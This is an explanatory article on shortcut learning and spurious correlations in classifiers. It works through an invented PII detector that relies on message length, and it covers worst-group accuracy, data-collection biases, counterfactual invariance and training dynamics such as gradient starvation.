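# Spurious correlations in classifier training data: a PII detector that learns message length

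## What does it mean for a PII detector to learn message length?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Most modern classifiers learn their rules from labelled examples, which can contain patterns that nobody intended. Suppose most of the messages that people labelled as containing personal data happened to be long. A program trained on those messages can then score well by measuring length, even if it never learns to recognise a phone number. Machine learning researchers call the pattern in the data a spurious correlation, and they say that a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut.

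Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that identifies a person, such as a name, a phone number, an address or an account number. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *personally identifiable information*, also includes details that identify someone only in combination with others, such as a date of birth or a mother's maiden name. Organisations run PII detectors over text before they store it, share it or train other models on it. The model card for OpenAI's detector, Privacy Filter, lists email, support transcripts and application logs as examples of such text (OpenAI, 2026).

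Privacy Filter is a token-level detector. It labels each token (a word or a piece of a word) as background or as part of one of eight kinds of PII, so it replaces the name and the address in "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." with separate placeholders. A message-level detector gives a single verdict, PII or no PII, for the whole message. Amazon's text-analysis service offers both styles. AWS's *ContainsPiiEntities* describes a call that returns the types of PII in a text, with a score for each, and AWS's *DetectPiiEntities* describes one that also returns where each item begins and ends. The difference matters here because a token-level detector marks specific text, so a reader can see when the marked text isn't PII. A message-level verdict of "PII" looks the same whether the detector responded to an address or to the message's length.

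### Training and testing

To build a message-level detector, developers collect messages and people label each one. Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters θ, until the average error on those labelled messages is as small as possible. In the notation of Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, it looks for

θ* = arg min over θ of (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

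where x_i is a message, y_i its label, f_θ(x_i) the model's output and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label. The formula has no term for why a label is right. A feature that brings the average down is useful to training, whatever the feature is.

Developers test the trained model on a held-out set, a random share of the labelled messages that they set aside before training. These messages are new to the model, but because they were chosen at random, they come in the same mix as the training messages.

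### Ten thousand messages

This example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A detector's developers have 10,000 labelled messages, half with PII and half without. Messages of more than 50 words count as long. Label and length divide the messages into four groups, and the last column gives the output of a very crude detector that flags every long message as PII and no others.

| Group | Messages | An invented member | Verdict of the length rule |
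|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with PII | 4,500 | "Hello, I ordered a desk lamp on the third of March and it still has not arrived. The tracking page has shown the same depot for nine days. Please send a replacement to Priya Nair, 14 Alder Close, Leeds, and leave it with the neighbour if nobody answers, because I work until seven most evenings this month." | PII (right) |
| Short, with PII | 500 | "Can you ring me back on 020 7946 0018 after six?" | No PII (wrong) |
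| Long, without PII | 500 | "The new version of the app is slower than the old one. When I open the calendar, the screen stays white for several seconds, and when I scroll back to last month it freezes completely. I have restarted the phone, cleared the cache and installed the update again, and none of that made any difference to the problem." | PII (wrong) |
| Short, without PII | 4,500 | "Is the office open on Monday?" | No PII (right) |

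The rule is right on 9,000 of the 10,000 messages, or 90%. If the developers hold out 2,000 messages at random for testing, they get roughly 900, 100, 100 and 900 from the four groups, and the rule again scores about 90%. On a test with 2,500 messages from each group, it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. If the proportions are reversed, so that 4,500 of the PII messages are short and 4,500 of the harmless ones are long, it scores 10%.

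The rule is the same in all these tests. It is always 100% accurate in two groups and 0% accurate in the other two, and only the number of messages in each group changes. For this reason researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where a model does worst, alongside the average. For the length rule, the average looks respectable but the worst-group accuracy is 0%. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the contrast in terms of loss in their survey of the field, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*: ordinary training minimises the expected loss over all groups, weighted by how common each group is, while the worst-group loss is the largest loss in any one group.

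A trained detector will seldom rely on length alone. More plausibly, it recognises some phone numbers in short messages and uses length when the wording is less clear. Suppose its accuracy in the four groups, in the order of the table, is 99%, 60%, 70% and 98%. It then scores about 95% on the original mix, 82% on equal groups and 68% on the reversed mix. A developer who saw only the 95% score would have little reason to investigate further.

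Drops of this size occur in real models. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) added the word "honestly" to short texts labelled by emotion, more often when the emotion was stronger, and then trained BERT, a widely used language model, to name the emotion. BERT's accuracy was 91% on a test with the same pattern and 20% when the pattern was reversed. *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks* (Baillargeon and Lamontagne, 2022) trained models on texts whose length perfectly separated the classes. On three of four tasks, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when the link between length and class was reversed.

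### What the two errors cost

The length rule misses the phone number in the request to ring back, so the number ends up in whatever archive, report or training set the detector was meant to protect. The rule also flags the complaint about the app, which contains nothing personal. Depending on the system, the flagged message may be deleted, masked or held for a person to read, which loses a bug report or takes up a reviewer's time. OpenAI warns of both errors in medical, legal, financial and similar settings, where missed items can expose sensitive information and excess redaction can remove context that reviewers and auditors need.

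False positives are also easier to notice than misses, because a person who checks flagged messages will soon find long ones without PII, while messages that pass usually get no second look. In the original mix, the rule misses 500 of the 5,000 messages with PII. Some teams might accept that 10% miss rate, but those 500 are all of the short messages with PII. On a chat service where people type their phone numbers in one line and paste in long error logs, the same detector's miss rate could approach that of the reversed mix, 4,500 in 5,000.

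### Which correlations count as spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third variable. Machine learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the literature and found very few papers that rely on a causal definition. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, because it does not carry over to new data, because a person doing the task would not use it, or because using it does harm. A correlation can face one of these objections without the others, but all four apply to a detector that relies on length. Word count does not make a message personal, the 90% depends on the mix of messages, a human reader would look for the phone number, and people whose short messages the detector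 misses have their data exposed.

Ravuru and Srivastava formally define a label and an attribute as spuriously correlated when the probability of the label given the attribute differs from the overall probability of the label. In the example, P(PII | long) is 0.9 and P(PII) is 0.5, so length qualifies. This definition is too broad on its own, because it also covers attributes that a detector should use. The presence of somebody's home address, for instance, raises the probability of the PII label to 1. The inequality can identify informative attributes, but people still have to judge which of them belong to the meaning of the label.

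Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make that judgement more exact with two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if one changed the feature in an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with neither would produce the label. Length scores close to zero on both. Someone could pad the request to ring back with sixty words about the weather and it would still contain a phone number; someone could cut the complaint about the app to one line and it would still contain nothing personal. (Padding that itself includes a name would change the label, but through the name.)

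The words around a phone number help show whether it is personal. The same digits are personal after "ring me back on" but not after "our switchboard is", and OpenAI's category for phone numbers covers only those associated with a private person. A detector often needs these words to classify a number correctly, though they are not enough on their own. It should use them, so the content cue, which is the evidence a PII detector is meant to rely on, includes both the personal data and the words that show what it is.

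In this example, length is spuriously correlated with the label. The 4,500 long messages with PII and the 4,500 short ones without it are aligned examples, because length predicts their true label. The 500 short messages with PII and the 500 long ones without it are conflicting examples, because length predicts the wrong label. The terms follow *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), which calls a sample bias-aligned if the unintended rule classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if it does not. The length rule's accuracy on any test is the share of aligned examples in it.

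### Shortcuts and their neighbours

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcut learning" for a range of failures that researchers had previously discussed as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious movements. The paper's examples include laboratory rats that appeared to tell colours apart by sight but were smelling the paint, and image classifiers that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. In another example, a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's usual rate.

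Geirhos and his co-authors define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on held-out data from the same source, but fails on systematically different data where the intended rule succeeds. They demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the layout no longer matched the category, because it had learned position instead of shape. Position never contradicted the label in the training pictures, whereas 1,000 of the 10,000 messages in the PII example contradict the length rule, so the detector has some evidence against the shortcut.

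This definition separates a shortcut from overfitting, which held-out tests are designed to catch. An overfitted detector might memorise all its training messages, scoring 100% on them but no better than chance on new ones, and the gap between the two scores reveals the overfitting. The length rule scores 90% on both, so there is no gap. Adding more test messages drawn in the same way would only give a more precise estimate of that score.

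Label leakage is harder to distinguish from a length shortcut, because the term has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, a model trains on information that it will not have in deployment. If annotators had typed "redact" at the end of every message with PII and nobody had removed the word, the detector would learn to look for it and would fail as soon as it was deployed. A detector that relies on length would keep producing verdicts that look normal, because every incoming message has a length. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, use the term broadly, for any spurious relationship that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed their data, and they include the pneumonia case. A length shortcut could also count as leakage in this sense. The narrow sense is more useful for a developer because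 the remedy for a stray annotation is to delete it, which is not possible with message length.

Finally, a model may not use a correlation that is present in its training data. Nam and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits tinted so that colour matched digit in 99% of the images. They then tested the networks on images where every combination of colour and digit was equally common. Networks trained to name the digit reached 50% accuracy, against 96% for networks trained without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour, the correlation was just as strong, but accuracy was 99.97%, against 100% without it. They argue that colour is easier to learn than shape, so a network relies on colour in the first task and doesn't need shape in the second.

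The same holds for text, and it can vary between models. Ravuru and Srivastava looked for surface patterns that correlate with the label in a large collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then removed each pattern without changing the text's meaning and checked whether the model's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same pairs, relied on six, and did not use patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used. On a sentiment task, they found no pattern that the model used, and retraining to remove the candidate patterns brought no improvement. The counts of 4,500, 500, 500 and 4,500 therefore show only that a detector could use length to improve its predictions, and two detectors trained on the same 10,000 messages might differ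 in whether they do.

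## Why does length predict the label, and is that always misleading?

In the invented set of 10,000 messages, 90% of the long messages contain PII and 10% of the short ones do. Length is not part of the definition of PII, so the difference must come from how people write or how the developers gathered the messages. Some of the difference can be genuine, because a longer message has more room for a name or a phone number. Researchers disagree about how much of it a classifier should use, partly because they want different things from a classifier.

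### How the link gets into the data

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) separates three mechanisms that can make a feature correlate with a label. A feature is label-generated when the label comes first and shapes the text. Confounding occurs when a common cause affects both the label and the feature. Selection bias occurs when the dataset mostly includes messages whose label and feature agree, although the messages and labels themselves are unchanged. Any of these could have produced the counts of 4,500, 500, 500 and 4,500.

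Label-generated length differences arise when someone writes messages to fit a given label. Developers often need such messages because real personal data is hard to share and can be scarce. Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov (2025), in *SPY*, report that only 24% of the student essays in one PII competition contain any personal data. They therefore had a language model write legal questions and medical consultations, then add placeholders for personal details in two further rounds. A program filled the placeholders with invented data. In their example, the model adds a twelve-word sentence to an already complete text to include an email address. After two rounds, the average legal text held about eight personal items. If each item came with a sentence of that length, the additions would total nearly a hundred words. SPY marks the items inside each text, so the extra length does no obvious harm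 there. But if a developer used the final texts as the PII class and the versions from before those two rounds as the harmless class, the PII class would be longer by construction.

The same effect appears when people write examples for assigned labels. To build SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference (the sentence-pair task described earlier), researchers showed crowd workers a sentence and asked for three more: one that must be true given the first, one that might be true and one that cannot be true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers' sentences differed in length by label. The median "might be true" sentence had 9 tokens, while 60% of the "must be true" sentences had 7 or fewer. Half of all sentences with at least 12 tokens were in the "might be true" class, which makes up only about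 a third of the data.

Workers were probably saving effort. They could quickly write a sentence that must be true by deleting words from the original, or one that might be true by adding a purpose or a reason. The examples in the official guidelines followed the same pattern. For a picture of two dogs running through a field, they offered the four-word "There are animals outdoors" as a sentence that must be true and the eight-word "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be. Length was one of several clues to the label. A simple classifier given only the workers' sentences, without the originals, chose the right label for 67% of SNLI, compared with 34% for guessing the most common label. The length difference was smaller in MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied genres. Contractors who write "a message with personal data" and "a message without" could easily fall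 into similar habits, such as writing a letter of complaint for the first and a one-line question for the second.

Confounding can make length predict the label even when nobody wrote the messages with a label in mind. Suppose a company takes half its training messages from email and half from a chat window. People sign their emails, so 95% of the emails contain PII, and 95% are long. Chat customers have already logged in, so only 5% of the chats contain PII, and 5% are long. Suppose also that length and PII are independent within each channel. A long message is then 95% likely to be an email, so its chance of containing PII is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 90%. The confounding is more extreme if a team takes its PII messages from a text generator and its harmless ones from an old archive.

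Selection bias could create the correlation if the company started with 2,500 messages in each of the four groups and let annotators skip the awkward ones. A short message with PII may contain only a bare number, which is hard to judge without context. A long message without PII is tedious, because the annotator has to read to the end to be sure. If annotators skipped eight of every nine messages in these two groups and none in the others, 90% of the remaining long messages would contain PII and 90% of the remaining short ones would not.

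Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use this kind of rejection as a general model of human bias in data collection. Start with equal numbers of long messages with and without PII, and let the collector discard a share r of those without. For every long PII message there are then 1 − r long harmless ones, so

P(PII | long) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 0.5 when r = 0 and 0.9 when r = 8/9. It does not depend on the number of messages, so collecting ten times as many in the same way leaves the bias unchanged and gives the model more examples to learn it from.

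Every label in these datasets can be correct. Gururangan and colleagues point out that an artifact of this kind is a fault in the mix of examples, not in any single example, so rechecking the labels will not uncover it. The counts also don't show why length predicts the label. A developer who suspects the channel can compare emails only with emails. If the channel is the sole cause, length should no longer predict the label among emails. If the cause is that annotators skipped messages, length will still predict the label there, and the skipped messages are the place to look.

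We can measure how much length reveals about the label. In *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021) take the uncertainty about the label that remains when only the shortcut is known and subtract the uncertainty that remains when the whole text is known. They measure it in nats, a unit of information. In the 10,000 messages, the uncertainty about the label is 0.693 nats at the start and 0.325 nats once we know whether the message is long. Length alone therefore removes slightly more than half of the uncertainty. If the full text settles the label, the content has to account for only the remaining 0.325 nats.

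### When length is real evidence

Suppose that each word of a message has the same small chance p of starting an item of PII, independently of the other words. The chance that none of n words does so is (1 − p)^n, and therefore

P(PII in n words) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.002, or one item per 500 words on average, this comes to 3.9% for a message of 20 words and 63% for one of 500. No collector has distorted anything here. Longer messages simply offer more opportunities. (Real PII tends to come in clusters, such as a signature with a name, a phone number and an address, so for the same number of items the true figure at 500 words would be lower.)

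Whether this effect could explain the link between length and PII in the 10,000 messages depends on how long the long ones are. The developers collected equal numbers of messages with and without PII, which changes the percentages but not the odds ratio, so the odds ratio is the fair comparison. The odds of PII are 9 to 1 for long messages and 1 to 9 for short ones, a ratio of 81. Under the formula, going from 10 words to 500 multiplies the odds by about 85, which would be enough. Going from 10 words to 60, roughly the length of the two long messages in the table, multiplies them by only about 6. If those two are typical, most of the link must come from how the developers collected the data.

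The value of p also varies with the kind of text. On a chat service where people mainly leave their contact details, p might be 0.02, and a 20-word message would then contain PII 33% of the time. In pasted error logs, p might be 0.0001, and a 500-word log would contain PII 5% of the time. Within each kind of text, a longer message is still more likely to contain PII, but when the two are pooled, the short messages are more likely to contain it. A detector that had learned "long means PII" from office email would therefore be wrong about this traffic, even though the formula holds for each kind of text.

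A detector built only for the best average accuracy should still use length as a prior, the probability it assigns before reading the message. At p = 0.002, the odds against PII in a 20-word message are about 24 to 1, so the detector should flag the message only if the wording favours PII by more than that. In a 500-word message the odds favour PII, so the detector should flag it even without further evidence.

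The prior, however, describes text the detector has not read. Once the detector has read the message, each word or phrase i has its own probability q_i of being PII. If these are independent, the probability that the message contains PII is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_n). The per-word formula is the special case in which every q_i still equals p. After a competent reading, a sentence such as "The tracking page has shown the same depot for nine days" adds almost nothing to this probability, and neither do fifty more like it. Length therefore adds less information as the detector reads better, and it keeps its full predictive value only for text the detector never sees. If a detector reads the first 350 words of a 1,000-word message, the other 650 have a 73% chance of containing PII at p = 0.002, and it would be sensible to hold the message for review.

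Privacy rules are a further reason for caution, because they protect personal data wherever it occurs. A customer who sends a phone number in a one-line message has the same claim to protection as one who includes it in a long letter. Average accuracy counts all errors equally, so it can improve when a detector requires more evidence to flag short messages, even though all the harm falls on the people who write them. An organisation could reasonably use length to decide which messages its reviewers open first, but using it to decide that a particular short message contains no PII is much harder to defend.

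### Should any single feature predict the label?

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries information about the label, so P(y | x_i) is uniform for every feature x_i. In their main example, the word "amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews than in unfavourable ones, but a competent reader judges the whole sentence because the word can also be negated or sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues therefore count the correlation between "amazing" and praise as spurious, along with every other correlation between a simple feature and a label in a language-understanding task.

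They concede that a system meant only to classify reviews accurately should exploit the word. Their objection applies when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment. The disagreement with the accuracy argument is therefore much narrower, since the two sides recommend different things for different purposes. A PII detector falls between these two purposes. Nobody deploys one to test linguistic competence, but its users do want it to work on chats, letters and logs, and average accuracy on one mix of messages doesn't measure that.

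For length, the competency principle sensibly implies that half of the messages in every length band should contain PII, so that length alone does not help predict the label. It also guards against correlations weaker than the 90% in the running example. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI, and compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical evidence of a link to each label against the 50 for which it was weakest. On average, the first group raised the model's probability for the label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the second. Many words in the first group were very common ones, such as "for" and "to", that were only slightly correlated with a label. The model would not normally see one-word inputs, so these figures are a rough guide, but they suggest that a correlation does not have to be extreme to influence a model.

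The principle is less convincing for features that belong to the content cue. Applied to the @ sign, it would require half of all messages with an email address to be harmless. A test set with many company helpdesk addresses could meet that requirement and would be useful. But if all training data had to meet it, the detector couldn't learn that email addresses are often personal. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues more generally that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data, while too much discards meaningful signal. Even Gardner and colleagues make exceptions. When they study whether a phrase attaches to a verb or a noun, they accept that the pair "have" and "of" nearly determines the answer by itself, and they do not call it an artifact.

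Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that real data could rarely satisfy the principle. He uses a small grammar in which each sentence has a subject, a linking verb that may be negative, and an adjective, as in "the pizza wasn't delicious", and the label is the writer's sentiment. For all three parts to be uninformative about the label, writers must like every food equally often, and exactly half of the verbs must be negative in both favourable and unfavourable sentences. Any departure from this balance makes at least one part informative, even when nothing has happened that should be called bias. In a larger grammar, more such coincidences would have to hold.

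Eisenstein's main point is that whether a feature is informative about the label is a separate question from whether changing the feature would change the label. If writers happen to like pizza more than sushi, the subject predicts the sentiment, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment. The reverse can also happen. Suppose half of the messages in a dataset contain PII, and a developer adds helpdesk and switchboard numbers until half of the messages with phone numbers contain no PII. The presence of a phone number is then uninformative by itself. But deleting a customer's number from a message with no other personal data still changes the label from PII to no PII, so a detector that ignored phone numbers would miss messages like this one.

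He recommends that researchers concentrate on features that help predict the label even though changing them does not change the label. Harmless padding in a PII message is one such feature. A table of counts cannot establish this, because one must know what PII is to say that padding does not create it.

### Changing the length while keeping the PII

This test of changing a feature and checking whether the label changes needs some care when the feature is length. The probability of necessity that Joshi and colleagues use rests on the same test, and they write that their analysis covers text length as well as words. But one can change a message's length only by adding or removing particular words, and whether the label changes depends on which words those are.

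The complaint about the desk lamp has 57 words in three sentences, and only the third contains PII, Priya Nair's name and address. Deleting the third sentence leaves 28 words and no PII, while deleting the first two leaves 29 words and all of the PII. The remaining length is nearly the same, but only the first cut changes the label. Length therefore has close to zero necessity only if the person cutting the message leaves the personal data alone. Joshi and colleagues distinguish dependence through a common cause from dependence because words affect the label, and note that one feature can show both. Total word count does so here, because the filler is connected with the label only through habits of writing and collection, while the words in the name and address determine the label and also add to the count.

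The distinction also answers part of the argument for competency problems. Any dependence on filler is a fault, but a detector should depend on words such as "ring me". Joshi and colleagues argue that depending on a necessary feature is a fault only when the model fails to use the other features it needs.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, provide a definition that can state this exactly. Let Z be something that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

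f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

with exceptions only in cases of probability zero. Everything depends on the choice of Z. Suppose Z were the writer's talkativeness. A talkative customer writes more filler, but may also volunteer a home address that a terse one would have left out. An invariant detector would have to give both messages the same verdict, and so would have to ignore the address. Veitch and colleagues describe the same difficulty with product reviews, where an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review that really is more helpful. They prove that an invariant predictor leaves out information of this kind even when it would be useful in every setting.

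For a PII detector, Z should be only the filler. Write a message as a pair (c, w), where c is the personal data with the words that show what it is, and w is everything else. The detector is invariant if f(c, w) = f(c, w′) for any two fillers of any length, provided that neither contains PII nor changes the meaning of c. The same definition works for a message without PII, except that c contains only whatever might be mistaken for personal data. What counts as filler depends on the task. Zhu and colleagues treat common words such as "I" and "you" as surface cues in sentiment and similar tasks, though they admit that this is debatable. In PII detection, the "me" in "ring me back" clearly belongs to c.

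Nobody observes the same message with every possible filler, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. The conditions depend on how the data arose. Here, ⟂ means "is statistically independent of", and Y is the true label.

| How the data arose | Condition | For a PII detector |
|---|---|---|
| The label shapes the text, as when people write messages to order | f(X) ⟂ Z given Y | Among messages with PII, the share flagged is the same whatever the amount of filler; likewise among messages without PII |
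| The text determines the label, and a common cause links the label with Z | f(X) ⟂ Z | The share of all messages flagged is the same whatever the amount of filler |
| The text determines the label, and selection alone links the label with Z | f(X) ⟂ Z given Y | As in the first row |

The last row also requires the association to be "purely spurious", roughly meaning that the part of the text unaffected by Z would be enough to predict the label if the association did not exist. The two conditions are generally incompatible, so a developer has to choose between them. Penalties that enforce the wrong one can discard useful information or fail to produce invariance.

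Emails and chats seem to belong in the second row, because annotators read the text to decide the label and the channel is a common cause. But a perfect detector would fail that row's condition, which requires equal flagging rates for long and short messages. On the 10,000 messages, it would flag 90% of the long ones and 10% of the short ones, because those are the shares that contain PII. The condition assumes that the part of the text that Z does not affect is also independent of Z in the data, an assumption Veitch and colleagues acknowledge as their main limitation. It fails here because email brings both more filler and more personal details. Equal flagging rates would therefore force the detector to miss PII in long messages or flag short ones that contain none.

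The condition within each label suits PII better, because a perfect detector always satisfies it. The imperfect detector from the earlier example fails it. It flags 99% of long messages with PII but only 60% of short ones, and 30% of long messages without PII but only 2% of short ones. Satisfying the condition would still not prove invariance, because padding might push some messages over the threshold and others under it, and leave the averages equal.

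A direct check has to alter individual messages. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) divides such checks into invariance tests, which change something that should not affect the label, and sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should reverse it. Adding sixty words about the weather to "Can you ring me back on 020 7946 0018 after six?" is an invariance test, and the verdict should remain PII. Replacing the digits with "the same number" is a sensitivity test, and the verdict should change to no PII. This replacement keeps the message at eleven words, so a detector that uses only word count would give the same verdict before and after it.

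## Why does training settle on length?

A detector that recognised personal data perfectly would not need the word count, but training starts with a model that cannot yet recognise it and improves the model in small steps. Using length reduces the error from the first step. Recognising personal data usually takes longer to learn, and by then length has removed much of the error that would have driven that learning. A detector with only two inputs can show this.

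### A detector with two inputs

Let the label y be +1 for a message with PII and −1 for one without. The length input x_L is +1 for a long message and −1 for a short one, and it agrees with the label in 90% of messages, as in the invented set of 10,000. The content input x_C is +0.1 or −0.1, and its sign agrees with the label in 99% of messages. The detector multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

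f = w_L x_L + w_C x_C

The classifier predicts PII when f is positive. Its loss on a message is the standard logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf)), so f is the log-odds it assigns to PII.

The important assumption is that the content input is ten times smaller than the length input. An input's size represents how strongly its feature registers in the numbers the classifier starts from. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this the feature's availability and distinguishes it from predictivity, which is how well the feature predicts the label. Here, length is more available than content but less predictive.

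Both weights start at zero, where the detector gives each message a 50% chance of containing PII. Gradient descent then moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the average loss. At zero, the size of the gradient is half the average of y times the input:

length: ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4

content: ½ × 0.1 × (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.049

After one step with learning rate η, w_L is 0.4η and w_C is 0.049η. Multiplied by their inputs, these weights move the output by 0.4η for length and 0.0049η for content, so length has about 80 times the effect. The tenfold difference in scale applies twice, in the gradient and in the output, and content's better accuracy barely offsets it.

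At a learning rate of 1, training continues as follows.

| Steps | Length's contribution to f | Content's contribution to f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| About 1,100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Limit of long training | 2.2 | 4.6 |

For roughly the first 1,100 steps, the detector classifies messages by length whenever length and content indicate different answers, and it is 90% accurate. After that, it classifies these messages by content, and accuracy rises to 99%. A developer who stopped after 500 steps, having seen no improvement for hundreds of steps, would deploy a detector that relies on length.

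The factor of 80 applies to plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam's first step uses only the sign of each gradient. Both weights in the example would then move by the same amount, and length would have 10 times the effect of content. On six standard datasets with spurious correlations, they found that models trained with Adam coped better than models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples.

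### Why learning the content slows down

Each message affects the gradient in proportion to the probability that the detector gives to the wrong label. Suppose the length weight has reached ln 9, or 2.2, and the content weight is still close to zero. The detector then gives the wrong label a probability of 10% on the aligned messages and 90% on the conflicting ones. The gradient for content is now

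0.1 × 0.98 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.018

compared with 0.049 at the start. Content is as informative as before, but there is less error left for it to correct.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Under the formal definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. In that paper's main example, a network learns to separate two curved clusters of points. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor switching to Adam changed this, so Adam's advantage does not extend to every case.

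Starvation is only partial in the two-input detector, because length predicts the wrong label for 1,000 of the 10,000 messages. In the calculation above, these messages account for half of the remaining gradient for content, so each counts nine times as much as an aligned message. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, measured a similar ratio, between 9 and 17, in small transformers trained on data where a shortcut was right 90% of the time. The task was to say whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even.

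Their results suggest that a strong shortcut can sometimes help. A two-layer transformer learned the correct rule in 23 of 30 runs when the shortcut was right 90% of the time, but in none when it was right only half the time. They argue that once the shortcut fits most examples, the exceptions dominate the gradient and push the network towards the correct rule. The simplest one-layer model showed the opposite pattern, with successful runs falling from 10 to none as the shortcut became more reliable. The two-layer model's gain was also fragile, as 15 of 21 successful runs later relapsed under stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The correct rule, adding up numbers, is also hard for a network to discover from scratch. Developers who start from a pretrained language model need such a push less, because the model has already seen many phone numbers and addresses.

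### Where long training ends

If the two inputs are independent given the label, their odds multiply. A long message has odds of 9 to 1 in favour of PII, and a positive content input has odds of 99 to 1. The best predictor therefore adds or subtracts ln 9 = 2.2 for length and ln 99 = 4.6 for content to the log-odds. Gradient descent approaches these values, which correspond to weights of 2.2 and 46. Longer training therefore makes length less important relative to content, but the classifier still uses length.

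At the optimum, length alone never reverses the verdict at the usual 50% threshold, but it still changes the detector's confidence. A message with a positive content input has a 99.9% chance of containing PII if it is long and a 92% chance if it is short. If the developers reduce false alarms by flagging only messages above 95%, the detector misses the short one. Length also decides the verdict when the wording is less clear. A content cue that is right 80% of the time contributes ln 4, or 1.4, to the log-odds, which is less than the 2.2 from length.

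A model may use a shortcut such as length even when the content cue is never wrong and the best predictor could ignore length. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) explain why in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Early in training, every example has about the same loss, so the shortcut's weight grows in proportion to (2p − 1)B, where p is how often the shortcut agrees with the label and B is its scale. Later steps shrink the shortcut's share of the output, but slowly, because the gradients fade as the loss falls. Nagarajan et al. prove that the share then declines only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to a million.

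To test this on neural networks, they took a balanced set of images and copied the aligned ones until there were ten for every conflicting one. The copies added no new information, yet networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut.

Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a cause that unlimited training would not remove. Classifiers of this kind tend towards the max-margin solution, which uses the smallest weights that still classify every example by a set margin. Fitting more examples through their content generally takes larger weights. The weights can therefore be smaller if the classifier uses length for the 9,000 aligned messages and learns only enough about content to fit the 1,000 exceptions.

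Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give an extreme example. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, each with 300 inputs. One input gave the correct label every time. A shortcut input was ten times larger and agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 inputs were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the classifier was 100% accurate on the training examples but less than 40% accurate on a test where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. It had used the shortcut for the training examples where the shortcut was right and memorised the noise in the rest. A PII detector could similarly memorise incidental words in its 500 short messages with PII. It would then classify those messages correctly but miss new short messages with PII.

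### Simple rules come first

So far, the content cue has been a single number, but to recognize PII in a real message, the detector must combine the digits, their format and the words around them. To use length, it only has to compare one number with a threshold. Training tends to find simple rules, which researchers call simplicity bias.

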